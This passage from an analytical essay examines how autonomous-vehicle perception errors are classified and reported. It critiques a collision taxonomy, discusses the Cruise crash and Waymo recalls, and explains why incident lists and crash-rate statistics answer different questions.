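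They then tried to classify 116 collisions that companies had reported to California between January and September 2023, and succeeded with 114 (98%). In the other two, someone opened the door of a parked vehicle into the autonomous vehicle's path. But the lead author decided whether each collision fit, and 72 of the 116 (62%) went into a single class, "traffic agents", which mainly means other vehicles, so the classification does little to explain why those collisions happened.

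The classes suit physical obstacles well. Gates count as suspended objects, a chain across a driveway could too, and flood water is a road surface condition. The moon has no obvious class. Neither does a remote assistant's wrong answer, because the class for drivers covers people inside the vehicle.

Saffary and colleagues also apply the taxonomy to the Cruise crash of October 2023. They identify five elements: vulnerable road users, traffic agents, software, traffic infrastructure and ambient lighting. These describe the scene reasonably well, but all five would also have been present if the car had stayed where it first stopped. The list omits the misread impact that made the car drag the pedestrian. The software class mainly covers bugs and hackers, but Exponent found no software fault that could have contributed.

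The taxonomy deliberately has no class for unpredictable events, because the contents of such a class would be too varied to help developers. Users are asked to add new elements as they discover them. This is sensible for generating tests, but it means the taxonomy can include an unknown unknown only after someone has found it.

None of the published schemes replaces a record of where the error arose. Some newer tests, like the planner-aware metrics, come closer to testing the vehicle's decisions. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark that draws on the corner-case literature, tests planners on pairs of real scenes.

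### Whose mistakes reach the public record

Ten of the seventeen rows concern Waymo, and none concerns a robotaxi company outside the United States. Waymo's share does not show that its cars misread situations more often than other companies' cars. Its recalls covered 444 vehicles in early 2024 and 4,488 in November 2026, so filings could have risen sharply even if each car had improved.

The size of a recall is also a poor guide to how often an error occurs. In its report to NHTSA on the chains and gates, Waymo estimated that all 1,212 vehicles had the defect but listed only sixteen collisions. The vehicles ran the same software, so they all had the defect even if they never encountered a chain or gate.

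Most of what is known about causes comes from the companies or, for the October 2023 crash, from a consultancy that Cruise hired. Companies have some incentive to describe a defect narrowly, because a narrow defect is easier to declare fixed, although a narrow description can also be accurate. The entries under "where the error arose" are therefore less certain than those under "true situation".

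Tempe is the only case with a full independent investigation based on the vehicle's data. The NTSB's investigation of the Austin school-bus incidents may become the second. Those incidents include one on 14 January 2026, two days after the incident on East Oltorf Street, which involved a bus on a special-needs route. The agency intends to issue safety recommendations.

Misreadings without visible consequences mostly go unrecorded. If a car fails to react to a pedestrian who then turns back, it has made a serious error, but nobody files a report. Driver-assistance cases depend even more on chance, because an owner has to notice something odd on the screen and film it. The cases of the moon and the truck carrying traffic lights may be famous partly because they looked funny.

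### Misreadings and crash rates

Waymo's published crash rates are much more favourable. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the company claims that its cars have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians. Axios reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, gave the last figure as "12 times fewer" when he announced the school-bus recall.

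Waymo infers from these rates that its cars are much safer than human drivers overall, but regulators infer from the misreadings that a specific danger can be unacceptable before it has injured anyone. California banned the cars from its freeways after they repeatedly entered closed lanes, and NHTSA opened its recall query after cars continued to pass school buses.

Both inferences can be right, because the two bodies of evidence barely overlap. None of the ten Waymo rows in the table includes a reported injury, so removing all those events would not change the injury rates. BGR suggests that further school-bus incidents could jeopardise the pedestrian figure, but that would happen only if a car hit someone.

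An average can also hide a weakness that does cause injuries. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance and a robotaxi fleet has 20 over the same distance. If 1 of the 20 happens in a closed freeway lane, where human drivers would have had 0.1, the fleet has ten times as many injury crashes as human drivers in closed lanes but 80% fewer overall. A road worker could reasonably judge the fleet's record differently from a passenger on an ordinary city street.

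The rates are least informative about new conditions. Waymo published them around the time of the school-bus recall, only weeks after it opened freeway rides to the public, so they can include very little evidence about how the cars handle freeway closures.

BGR mentions a March 2025 Ars Technica report that reviewed Waymo's publicly reported incidents. Reviewers can use such incident records to check how individual crashes happened and who caused them. To check a crash rate, they also need the miles driven and a fair figure for human drivers on similar roads.

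We cannot conclude from the list of misreadings that the cars are worse than people, because human mistakes don't lead to recall reports. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes at least 24 times in 2026, but human drivers also drive into roadworks, and they pass school buses illegally millions of times a year.
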